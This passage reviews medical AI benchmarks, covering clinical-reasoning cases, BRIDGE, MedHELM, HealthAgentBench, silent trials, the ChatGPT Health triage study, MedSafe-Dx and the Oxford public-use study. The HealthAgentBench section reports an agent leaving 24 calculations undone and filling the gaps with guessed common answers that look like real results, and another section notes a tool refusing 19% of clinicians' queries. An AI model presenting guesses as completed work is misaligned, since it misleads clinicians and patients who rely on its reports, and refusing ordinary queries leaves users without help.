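Later work has used the same rule or milder ones. Ahmed and colleagues found that, for 46.1% of their questions, at least one of five commercial models could answer correctly without the image. Across their ten subject areas, adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points, so an average over mixed benchmarks can hide areas where images hardly matter. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question only if a panel of models averages at least two-thirds on it without the image. This prevents one model's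 lucky guess from removing a question, but may leave in a question that a single model has memorised.

*Seeing is Believing* (2026) instead examines why a model got a question right without the image. It treats the answer as a lucky guess if the model gave every option a probability below 65%, and distinguishes lucky guesses from correct answers due to badly worded questions or strong prior beliefs. A similar check could help B-Clean keep more of the sound questions, although many commercial models don't provide the probabilities it needs.

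Vohra claims that B-Clean overlooks replies that note the missing image but still name a disease. This objection seems misplaced for benchmark questions, since B-Clean checks only whether the final answer is right. But cleaning a benchmark doesn't stop a model from giving such replies in practice, so a hospital would still need to test what its own software does when a scan fails to arrive.

Writing questions from the images themselves may avoid much of the cleaning. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a general benchmark written this way, and removing the images lowered models' accuracy on its basic questions by 34 to 61 points. Asadi and colleagues recommend keeping new benchmarks private or updating them regularly, because models will otherwise learn the questions from the internet.

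## Tests built from clinical records and stages of care

Instead of exam questions, some researchers test models on routine hospital work, such as listing the possible diagnoses early in a case, coding a patient's notes for billing or reading a whole CT scan. Models score far lower on these tests than on MedQA, but much of the difference comes from stricter scoring, so the percentages can't be compared directly.

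### One case in five stages

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The researchers presented each case one stage at a time, whereas a licensing question usually gives all the facts at once. The models first had to give a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings so far. They then chose tests, named the final diagnosis and planned treatment, and answered some miscellaneous questions along the way. At most stages several answers could be right, and the model had to select all of them. Medical students marked the 16,254 replies against the manual's answer key.

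The models did best on the final diagnosis. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group's own account of the study, every model got it right more than 90% of the time but failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper makes a slightly weaker claim, that failure rates for differentials were "often" above 80%.

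Any answer that was not completely correct counts as a failure here, so small errors add up, as they do in PretexEval's joint scores. If a model judged each of ten listed diseases correctly 85% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰).

The paper's other figures suggest that something like this happened. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, which would be very hard to reach if the models had gotten only a fifth of the differentials right. In a regression across all the models, accuracy was 21 points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses. If the models got over 90% of final diagnoses right, they scored roughly 70% to 80% on differentials, so the accuracy figures must include credit for partly correct lists.

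An incomplete list can still be dangerous, because a doctor who leaves out a heart attack may not order the test that would reveal it. Adding an unlikely disease may lead only to an unnecessary test, but both mistakes count equally toward the failure rate. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, but the failure rate alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a list can also fail by being too long.

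The high scores on final diagnosis also call for some caution. The models received the next batch of findings even after a poor differential diagnosis, so the benchmark doesn't show whether they would have ordered the tests that made the diagnosis clear. The cases are public, so the models may have seen them in training. But the researchers turned off optional reasoning settings, which probably lowered the scores of some newer models. No doctors took the benchmark, so the models' scores can't be compared with doctors' scores on the same cases.

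### How the PrIME-LLM score works

Rao and colleagues wanted a single score that would penalise a model for being weak at one stage. They plotted each model's five accuracies on a radar chart, which has one axis per stage, and joined the points to make a polygon. The PrIME-LLM score is the area of this polygon divided by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are r₁ to r₅, in order around the chart, the score works out to

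(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5.

The scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, a wider spread than for ordinary accuracy. The researchers argue that this reveals differences between models that accuracy hides. But a model with the same accuracy r at every stage scores r², and squaring alone widens a range of 0.81–0.90 to 0.66–0.81. The two measures also rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98).

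The score also doesn't always reward even performance across stages. A model that gets 80% at every stage scores 0.64. A model that gets 50% on differentials and tests and 100% on everything else has the same average. It scores 0.65 if those two stages are next to each other on the chart, as they are in the paper's list, but 0.60 if they are apart. A hospital would learn more from the five separate accuracies.

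### Clinical text in nine languages

Unlike the MSD cases, which are tidy teaching examples, real notes contain abbreviations, spelling mistakes and unfinished sentences. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from 59 sets of real clinical text in nine languages. The texts include hospital records, case reports and online consultations. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in 2026.

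Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall score without solved examples, 44.8 out of 100. The table shows how much the best score varied by type of task.

| Task | Best score without examples | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Classifying a text, for instance by diagnosis | 70.9 | gpt-oss-120B |
| Finding medical terms and labelling them | 49.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
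| Judging how similar two texts are | 48.5 | HuatuoGPT-o1 72B |
| Summarising | 34.7 | Gemma 2 27B |
| Extracting events and their details | 31.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Answering questions in free text | 18.4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 | DeepSeek-R1 |

Wu and colleagues contrast DeepSeek-R1's 44.2 on BRIDGE with its 92 on licensing questions and call the difference sobering. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* instead compares DeepSeek-R1's exam score with Gemini's 44.8 on BRIDGE. Both comparisons are weak because the BRIDGE score averages several different measures. A summary isn't right or wrong in the way a multiple-choice answer is. Even a good doctor might score well below 100 on BRIDGE, and Wu and colleagues had no human results to compare with.

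Part of the problem was that models were unfamiliar with the kind of answer the task required. Five solved examples, chosen at random, can teach a model the expected labels and format but very little medicine, yet showing them improved 91 of the 95 models. With the examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall score, 55.5, and OpenBioLLM 8B, a small medical model, rose from 14.2 to 33.1. Most medically tuned models still did worse than general ones, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to outdated base models and to training on research papers instead of patient records.

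Medical coding remained the main weakness, with accuracy of only about 15% even with examples. The task requires exact codes. In the US version of ICD-10, for example, E11.9 means type 2 diabetes without complications and E11.22 means type 2 diabetes with chronic kidney disease. A model that chose E11.9 for a diabetic patient with chronic kidney disease would be wrong despite recognising the diabetes. Because there are tens of thousands of codes, guessing would score close to zero, compared with 20% or 25% on a multiple-choice exam.

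One pair of tasks works like the perturbation tests in earlier sections. It gives models the same clinical statements in English and in a full Russian translation, and every model did better in English. Hospitals that work in other languages can't assume that a model's score on an English test will hold in theirs.

### Notes, messages and administration

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) covers more of a hospital's work. A Stanford-led team listed 121 tasks, had 29 clinicians review the list and assembled 37 benchmarks to represent it. The team kept 14 of the datasets private, which makes contamination less likely. The nine models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

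DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did best, each winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons with the other models. This figure says nothing about how good they are in absolute terms. The average win rate is always 50%, so the leaders could have the same 66% whether all nine models were excellent or all nine were poor. The scores by category are more useful:

| Category | Range of scores, nine models |
|---|---|
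| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Help with medical research | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

The models did worst in the administration category. They also did badly on some tasks that require exact results, such as assigning billing codes, calculating medical values from a patient's notes and writing database queries.

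The method of scoring may explain part of this pattern. Billing codes were checked against an answer key, while a jury of three AI models graded the free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. On 56 answers, the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. The jury was about as reliable as another clinician, but neither figure is high. A much simpler program that measures similarity to a reference answer reached 0.44. The high scores for notes and messages are therefore weaker evidence than the low scores for coding.

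### Agents working on raw patient data

Difficulty with calculations may matter less for an AI agent that can write and run its own code. Agents can also open files and decide what to examine next. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tested agents on real patient records and images, with short instructions and no web access. In one task, an agent gets several years of a patient's chest X-rays and a report containing deliberate errors, and has to correct the report. Each task is scored pass or fail.

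The October 2026 version has 75 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43 of them (57.3%), ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 38 each. This lead could be due to chance, because each task was attempted only once and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from about 46% to 68%. Progress between generations is much clearer, since the previous Opus model, Opus 5, passed only 24 of the same tasks.

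Results varied greatly by type of work:

| Type of task | Best result | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Querying records and calculating answers | 6 of 6 | Opus 5.5 |
| Building models that predict disease or survival | 11 of 11 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Marking tumour areas on pathology slides | 9 of 10 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Finding errors planted in a hospital database | 4 of 8 | Opus 5.5 |
| Identifying abnormalities on CT scans | 3 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol |
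| Answering questions about MRI scans | 2 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 |

CT and MRI were the main weakness. The agents opened the scans and looked at individual slices, but still disagreed with the reference labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that, besides poor vision, the way the agents displayed the images or how much they could keep track of at once may also have contributed. An agent also passes a CT task only if it labels every abnormality correctly, which lowers scores just as requiring a perfect differential does.

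The researchers gave the agents 51 questions about patient records, first divided among five tasks and then combined in one. Opus 5 answered 48 correctly when the questions were divided and 27 when they were combined. In the combined task, it left 24 calculations undone and filled the gaps with the answers that were most common in its training examples. This failure would matter more in a hospital than its effect on the score suggests, because such guesses would be hard to tell from real results in a report. Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both times.

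Sina's *微软研究院打造的医疗AI"考场* (2026) reported in July that the best agent passed about 42% of the 54 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark. That figure can't be compared with the current one because the researchers changed the tasks. They also discard any category in which every agent passes every task, so the overall score understates how much of this kind of work agents can do. There are no results for human specialists, and none of the tasks requires an agent to treat a patient.

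### General models against specialised clinical tools

Other results from 2026 suggest that high exam scores do carry over to clinicians' questions. In June, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reported in *Nature Medicine* that they had compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two specialised language-model tools that help clinicians look up medical evidence. The general models did better on all three tests: 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench prompts and 100 queries that clinicians had sent to the hospital's own GPT service.

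The percentages in the table come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and the ratings come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' queries (rated 1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
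| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The reviewers initially saw only the first two tests, and one of them thought the study had fundamental flaws. MedQA and HealthBench are both public, and the researchers had not checked whether the general models had trained on them. OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model was the only grader, and another OpenAI model came first. The reviewer also objected to single-turn testing, in which a system gets one prompt and writes one free-text answer, because this may favour chatbots over tools designed for looking things up. The specialised tools may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had to use them through a web browser, with hidden settings they couldn't control.

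The researchers added the clinicians' queries in response. Nobody had published these queries, so the models are very unlikely to have trained on them. Twelve physicians rated the answers, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. All twelve rated the general models above the specialised tools. This result addresses most of the objection about contamination. It does less to address the objection about single-turn testing, because the new test also rated answers to individual queries.

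The new test may favor general chatbots, because its queries came from people who had chosen to put them to a GPT model. Physicians often gave the same answer slightly different marks, although 89% to 95% of their ratings were within one point of each other. UpToDate also refused to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models and OpenEvidence. If each refusal got the lowest mark, UpToDate's remaining answers would have averaged (3.17 − 0.19)/0.81, or about 3.7, which is level with Gemini. Its overall average of 3.17 could therefore reflect frequent refusals, which are inconvenient, rather than poor answers. The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts.

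OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the NYU study. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company said the researchers had asked to use its software in a competing product and hadn't disclosed this. The researchers stand by the study and say they made the required disclosures. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat the general models, but the company had helped collect the data and had paid the physicians who rated the answers. More independent support for the NYU result comes from *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, in which blinded raters at several centres preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to OpenEvidence and to Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device.

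The public tests and the private queries separated the two groups of systems in the same way. This suggests that MedQA scores reflect more than memorised questions and exam tricks, because the systems that scored higher also wrote better answers to new questions from working clinicians. But five systems are too few to show how closely the scores are related, and the ranking doesn't show that any system is good enough to use without supervision.

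*The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, a November 2026 article, says that recent tools have in many cases outperformed expert clinicians on established assessments of clinical reasoning, but that real-world applications are still few. Such comparisons are more useful to a hospital if the cases resemble its own. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 cases written in Kenya. Physicians rated answers from five models and from Kenyan clinicians for accuracy, safety and suitability for local conditions, without knowing the source of each answer.

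### Measuring the route to the answer

Even a fair comparison of answers leaves out how a system reached them. This matters more for agents, which may order tests or start treatment before they give a diagnosis. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, *PLOS Medicine*, July 2026) proposes measuring three things besides the result. Action appropriateness means taking sensible steps at the right time. Process safety means avoiding dangerous steps and doing essential checks. Resource stewardship means avoiding unnecessary tests, referrals and costs.

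Suppose two agents each see a young woman with abdominal pain, and both correctly diagnose appendicitis. The first asks about her symptoms, orders blood and pregnancy tests, and then orders an ultrasound, which confirms appendicitis. The second immediately orders a CT scan without checking whether she is pregnant, then orders an unnecessary MRI. A test that scores only the diagnosis would give both agents full marks, even though the second failed on process safety by exposing a possible pregnancy to radiation.

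A case rarely has only one acceptable route, so Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want panels of experts to define a range of good practice for each one. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* similarly argues that an answer that differs from the reference isn't automatically wrong, though it must still be safe and fit the evidence. The scoring of differential diagnoses could also improve if answer keys separated the diseases a doctor must consider from reasonable extras. A model would then fail for missing a heart attack but not for adding a rare infection.

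These tests would be expensive because they need realistic simulated hospitals and a lot of time from experts, who would also have to update the standards as practice changed. A badly chosen measure could also encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, an agent that earns points for ordering few medical tests might skip one that the patient needs.

*Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) proposes a design for tests of this kind but does not provide a finished benchmark. The tests would be a stage between fixed questions and studies in real clinics. They would check, for instance, whether an agent keeps track of earlier information and hands over to a person when it is unsure.

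### Silent trials

A silent trial tests a model on current patients without affecting their care. The hospital runs the model on data as they arrive but hides its output from the clinicians treating those patients. Researchers later compare the output with what happened to the patients. Because the data come from the hospital's own equipment and patients, a silent trial can expose problems that don't appear in benchmarks.

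*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage that would need surgery. It was a conventional image classifier, much narrower than a foundation model. On images set aside from the original data, it had an AUROC of 0.90, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen blocked kidney higher than a randomly chosen unblocked one. Guessing would give 0.50.

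In the silent trial, which began in August 2020, the AUROC was 0.50. All 523 of the model's results flagged a blocked kidney, but only 136 were correct. The results included repeat scans and came from 150 children, 105 of whom had no blockage. If doctors had relied on the model, they might have sent many of those 105 for unnecessary invasive tests.

The main cause of the model's poor performance on the new images was their file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, which can look the same to a person. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The researchers had first suspected differences between the patients, because the new ones were younger and more often had a blockage on the right side. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped, raising the AUROC only to 0.51.

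By then the researchers had used the trial's data to repair the model, so they needed new patients for a fair test. They retrained it and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91. Even so, only one alarm in five was correct. The model flagged 97% of the 75 blocked kidneys but also 46% of the others, which made about 73 correct alarms and 290 false ones.

More recent silent trials have covered other kinds of prediction. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, which ran a model that predicts the length of a child's stay on 1,052 admissions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a British hospital trust first ran its chest X-ray software in "shadow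 mode", another name for a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

The method works best when the hospital will eventually learn the right answer, which isn't always straightforward. In the Toronto study, a kidney counted as blocked if the child later had surgery, so the model was partly predicting the surgeons' decisions, including any mistaken ones. For a language model that answers clinicians' questions, experts would have to grade the replies. Consumer products that give triage advice to people at home are even harder to test this way, because there may be no clinician's decision to compare with the advice.

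An agent tested silently might request a scan that the doctors never ordered, and it would then have no result to use in its next decision. A hospital could therefore test the agent's first request this way, but not a whole course of care. Simulated cases can supply the missing results, but those results are only as realistic as the designers make them.

A silent trial also can't show how clinicians would respond to the model. They might follow its mistakes, ignore its correct warnings or stop reading its alarms when four in five are false. Studying their response requires a clinical trial in which they see the model's output. Kwong and colleagues treat the silent trial as a step towards one.

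## Testing health assistants on triage and with members of the public

Consumer health assistants advise people at home, with no clinician to check the advice. Much of that advice concerns triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. A patient can be harmed if the model misjudges the urgency, or if its advice is sound but doesn't affect what the patient does. Most tests measure only the first kind of failure.

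### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service within ChatGPT, on January 7, 2026. A team from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, started testing it two days later. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

The team wrote 30 scenarios in 21 clinical areas. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. This made 60 vignettes. For each one, ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter:

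- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes had one correct answer, and the other half, called edge cases, had two acceptable neighbouring answers.

The team ran each vignette 16 times with small variations, for 960 responses in all. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, always choosing C instead of D. It also recommended seeing a doctor for 65% of the problems that people could safely monitor at home.

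The 52% comes from 64 responses about only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). After a reviewer questioned the small sample, the team also tested four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Responses | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
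| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Across all six illnesses, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Both figures depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in everyday use.

The published explanations suggest that ChatGPT Health recognised the illnesses but misjudged their urgency. It identified "early or mild" ketoacidosis but advised a medical visit within two days, although even mild ketoacidosis needs emergency care. In the asthma case, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, even though the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, a sign that someone with asthma may be close to respiratory failure.

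### What changed the advice

The 16 variations follow a factorial design, which uses every possible combination of several features. Here, four features had two settings each (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16). The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. A friend or relative did or didn't play down the symptoms, and the patient did or didn't face an obstacle to getting care.

Half of the 16 versions include the relative's remark. The versions with and without it have the same mix of race, gender and obstacles, so a difference between the two groups' averages must come from the remark or from chance. The same 16 responses can be regrouped to measure the effect of each of the other features.

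| Feature added | Edge cases: advice differed from baseline | Clear urgent cases: rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Relative plays down symptoms | 3.3% → 13.3% | 17.9% → 13.4% |
| Obstacle to getting care | 7.1% → 9.6% | 17.0% → 14.3% |
| Black instead of white | 9.6% → 7.1% | 14.3% → 17.0% |
| Woman instead of man | 7.5% → 9.2% | 14.3% → 17.0% |

Only the relative's remark had a statistically significant effect, and only in edge cases. According to the abstract, most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but the study's *Peer Review File* shows that this was true of only 21 of 40. Both neighbouring answers were acceptable in these cases, and only 3 of the 480 edge-case responses fell below the safe minimum. The remark made the advice less consistent, but there is little evidence that it made the advice unsafe.

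The results for race and gender don't show that the advice was fair. The confidence interval for Black patients' odds ratio of under-triage runs from about 0.5 to 7.5, so the study could have missed a large difference by race.

A reviewer also pointed out that the variations hardly affected most answers, so the 960 responses are not independent tests. Asking about the same asthma attack 16 times gives a good estimate of performance on that attack, but little information about other emergencies.

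Test results made a bigger difference than any of the four features. Including them raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy on the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because it recommended fewer unnecessary doctor visits. But it missed ketoacidosis only when it had the test results, apparently because some of the values looked reassuring.

The team also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed its banner for a suicide crisis line. In seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient, it appeared all 16 times when the message left out laboratory results and never when the message included normal ones. This is a serious fault, because normal laboratory results don't make a patient with suicidal thoughts safer.

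The paper adds that the banner appeared more often when patients had no specific method in mind. The evidence for this is weak. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with a method in mind (17%) and 25 of 128 responses to the others (20%), and nearly all of these came from two scenarios.

### Whether the answer format caused the failures

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, that the company welcomed independent research but the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson added that OpenAI continually updates the model. OpenAI had already said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people will use it for triage anyway, and that OpenAI's own tests include emergency referrals.

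The unusual prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions, and to state its confidence as a percentage. It also had no option between "go to the ER now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the model could not recommend seeing a doctor the same day.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used both the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's style, with and without requiring the models to answer with a letter. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

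| Wording | Answer | Acceptable answers, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Requiring the models to answer with a letter did not cause extra failures here. The models did worst on emergencies when they could answer freely, but this is partly due to the scoring. Every free-text answer that counted as a miss was scored as C. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical reply told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. A physician who reviewed two such replies considered them safe.

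In an earlier experiment by the same group, requiring a letter answer did cause failures. The researchers wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text runs but in none of the runs where it had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 did so in all 25 free-text runs and 4 of the letter runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so every time in both formats. The effect of the format evidently depends on the model and the case. The group has withdrawn its earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage.

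The format can't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. With the original prompt, the six models recommended the emergency room for the asthma patient with test results in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health chose C for the same prompt and for 12 of the 15 variations on it. According to the study's log, it was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model, which may be part of the reason. It is less clear that ChatGPT Health was wrong about the asthma case without test results, because all six models did poorly on it in every format and the reviewing physician thought C was appropriate.

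A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its triage is right. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated 23 emergencies too low and expressed high confidence each time.

### MedSafe-Dx: weighing misses against false alarms

A model could avoid missing any emergency by sending everyone to hospital, so a useful triage score must also penalise needless escalation. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark run by the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, does this for 20 models and 900 cases.

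The patients are synthetic. A model reads a summary of the patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, lists up to five diagnoses, and can flag one of them as concerning. Of the 900 cases, 260 need only routine care. The other 640 need escalation, such as an urgent scan, a same-day referral or an urgent cancer referral within two weeks. A model that misses one of these cases has therefore not necessarily missed an emergency.

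Failing to flag a serious case costs 7 points. Flagging it for the wrong serious reason costs 1, as does flagging a harmless case. The benchmark gives the serious and harmless groups equal weight. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of the serious cases, gave the wrong reason for 5.3% and flagged 27.7% of the harmless ones, so its cost per 100 cases was

(7 × 1.9 + 5.3 + 27.7) / 2 = 23.15.

The benchmark compares this with a program that flags a possible heart attack in every patient. That program misses no serious cases, but it gives the wrong reason for 74.4% of them and flags all the harmless ones, so its penalty is (74.4 + 100)/2, or 87.2. A model's score is the percentage of this penalty that it avoids, which for Opus 5.5 is (87.2 − 23.15)/87.2, or 73.5%. A perfect model would score 100, and a model with a negative score does worse than the program that flags everyone.

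| Model | Score | Serious cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.2 | 2.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −116.6 | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The differences among the top five models are within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 missed about as few serious cases as the leading models but ranked lower, mainly because it raised more false alarms. Even the best models flagged more than a quarter of the harmless cases, which could lead to many unnecessary tests and referrals if clinicians followed the advice.

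The ranking depends partly on the 7-to-1 ratio. Cortico took it from studies of how much under-triage and over-triage health systems tolerate, and calls it provisional. If the penalty for a miss were 10 points instead, GPT-5.2 would overtake Gemini 3.8 Flash, which currently scores 61.5.

The answer key is a larger concern because its original rules treated every patient with a given disease as equally urgent. Under those rules, GPT-5.6 Terra was scored as making nine serious misses in a sample of 150 cases, but a later review agreed with only one. Cortico rewrote the rules and checked them on new cases, where they matched the reviewers' judgement 96.6% of the time.

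The reviewers were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which rank second and fourth on the benchmark, and Opus 5.5 helped draft the rules. These models may have an advantage because the answer key reflects their judgement. Clinicians are still checking the key.

The benchmark also leaves out cases in which the summary doesn't determine the right answer. In Cortico's audit, models gave unsafe answers to 27.0% of the excluded cases and 14.8% of the included ones, so the published miss rates are probably lower than the rates for patients in general.

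Cortico found no consistent effect when it told seven models that a clinician had already diagnosed a harmless condition. This may be because MedSafe-Dx excludes many ambiguous cases, and in the ChatGPT Health study a reassuring remark changed the advice only in such cases.

### Dangerous answers in a few clusters

A low average error rate can hide a question that a model repeatedly answers badly. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) describes an example from a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash on caregivers' questions about children's vision problems and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

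The models recommended the right course of action in 477 of 480 answers to standard questions and 339 of 360 answers to more complex ones. Clinicians found safety failures in 8 answers to the standard questions and 13 to the complex ones. Only three answers to the standard questions failed to recommend the right course of action, so at least five of the eight unsafe answers did recommend it.

All 8 failures on the standard questions came from two groups of related prompts, and all 13 on the complex ones came from two scenarios. This clustering means that most caregivers face almost no risk, but those who ask a particular question, perhaps about changing a child's ADHD medication, face a much higher risk than they would if failures were spread at random. It also makes the dangerous answers easier to fix or block, if someone finds them. The study had too few clusters to determine which model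 was safest.

### The Oxford study with members of the public

All of these tests give a model a complete description and score its reply. The University of Oxford study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people provide the description.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each one, they agreed on the best of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. For each scenario, participants decided what to do and named the conditions they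 had considered. Each group completed 600 scenarios.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition, both on its own and in conversation with a participant, and how often it chose the right response on its own.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right response, alone |
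|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the people using models named one, those odds would mean that about 47% of the control group did.

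### Where the information was lost

Information was lost both before and after the model gave its suggestions. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the full scenario but only 65.7% of the time in conversations with participants. One reason is that participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message was incomplete, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never mentioned any further symptoms.

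The second loss was about as large. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of its users' final answers included one. The three models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

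This failure came mostly from how people used the models, because the same models could usually name a relevant condition when given all the facts. More medical knowledge would not have helped when a user left out an important symptom or ignored the right suggestion.

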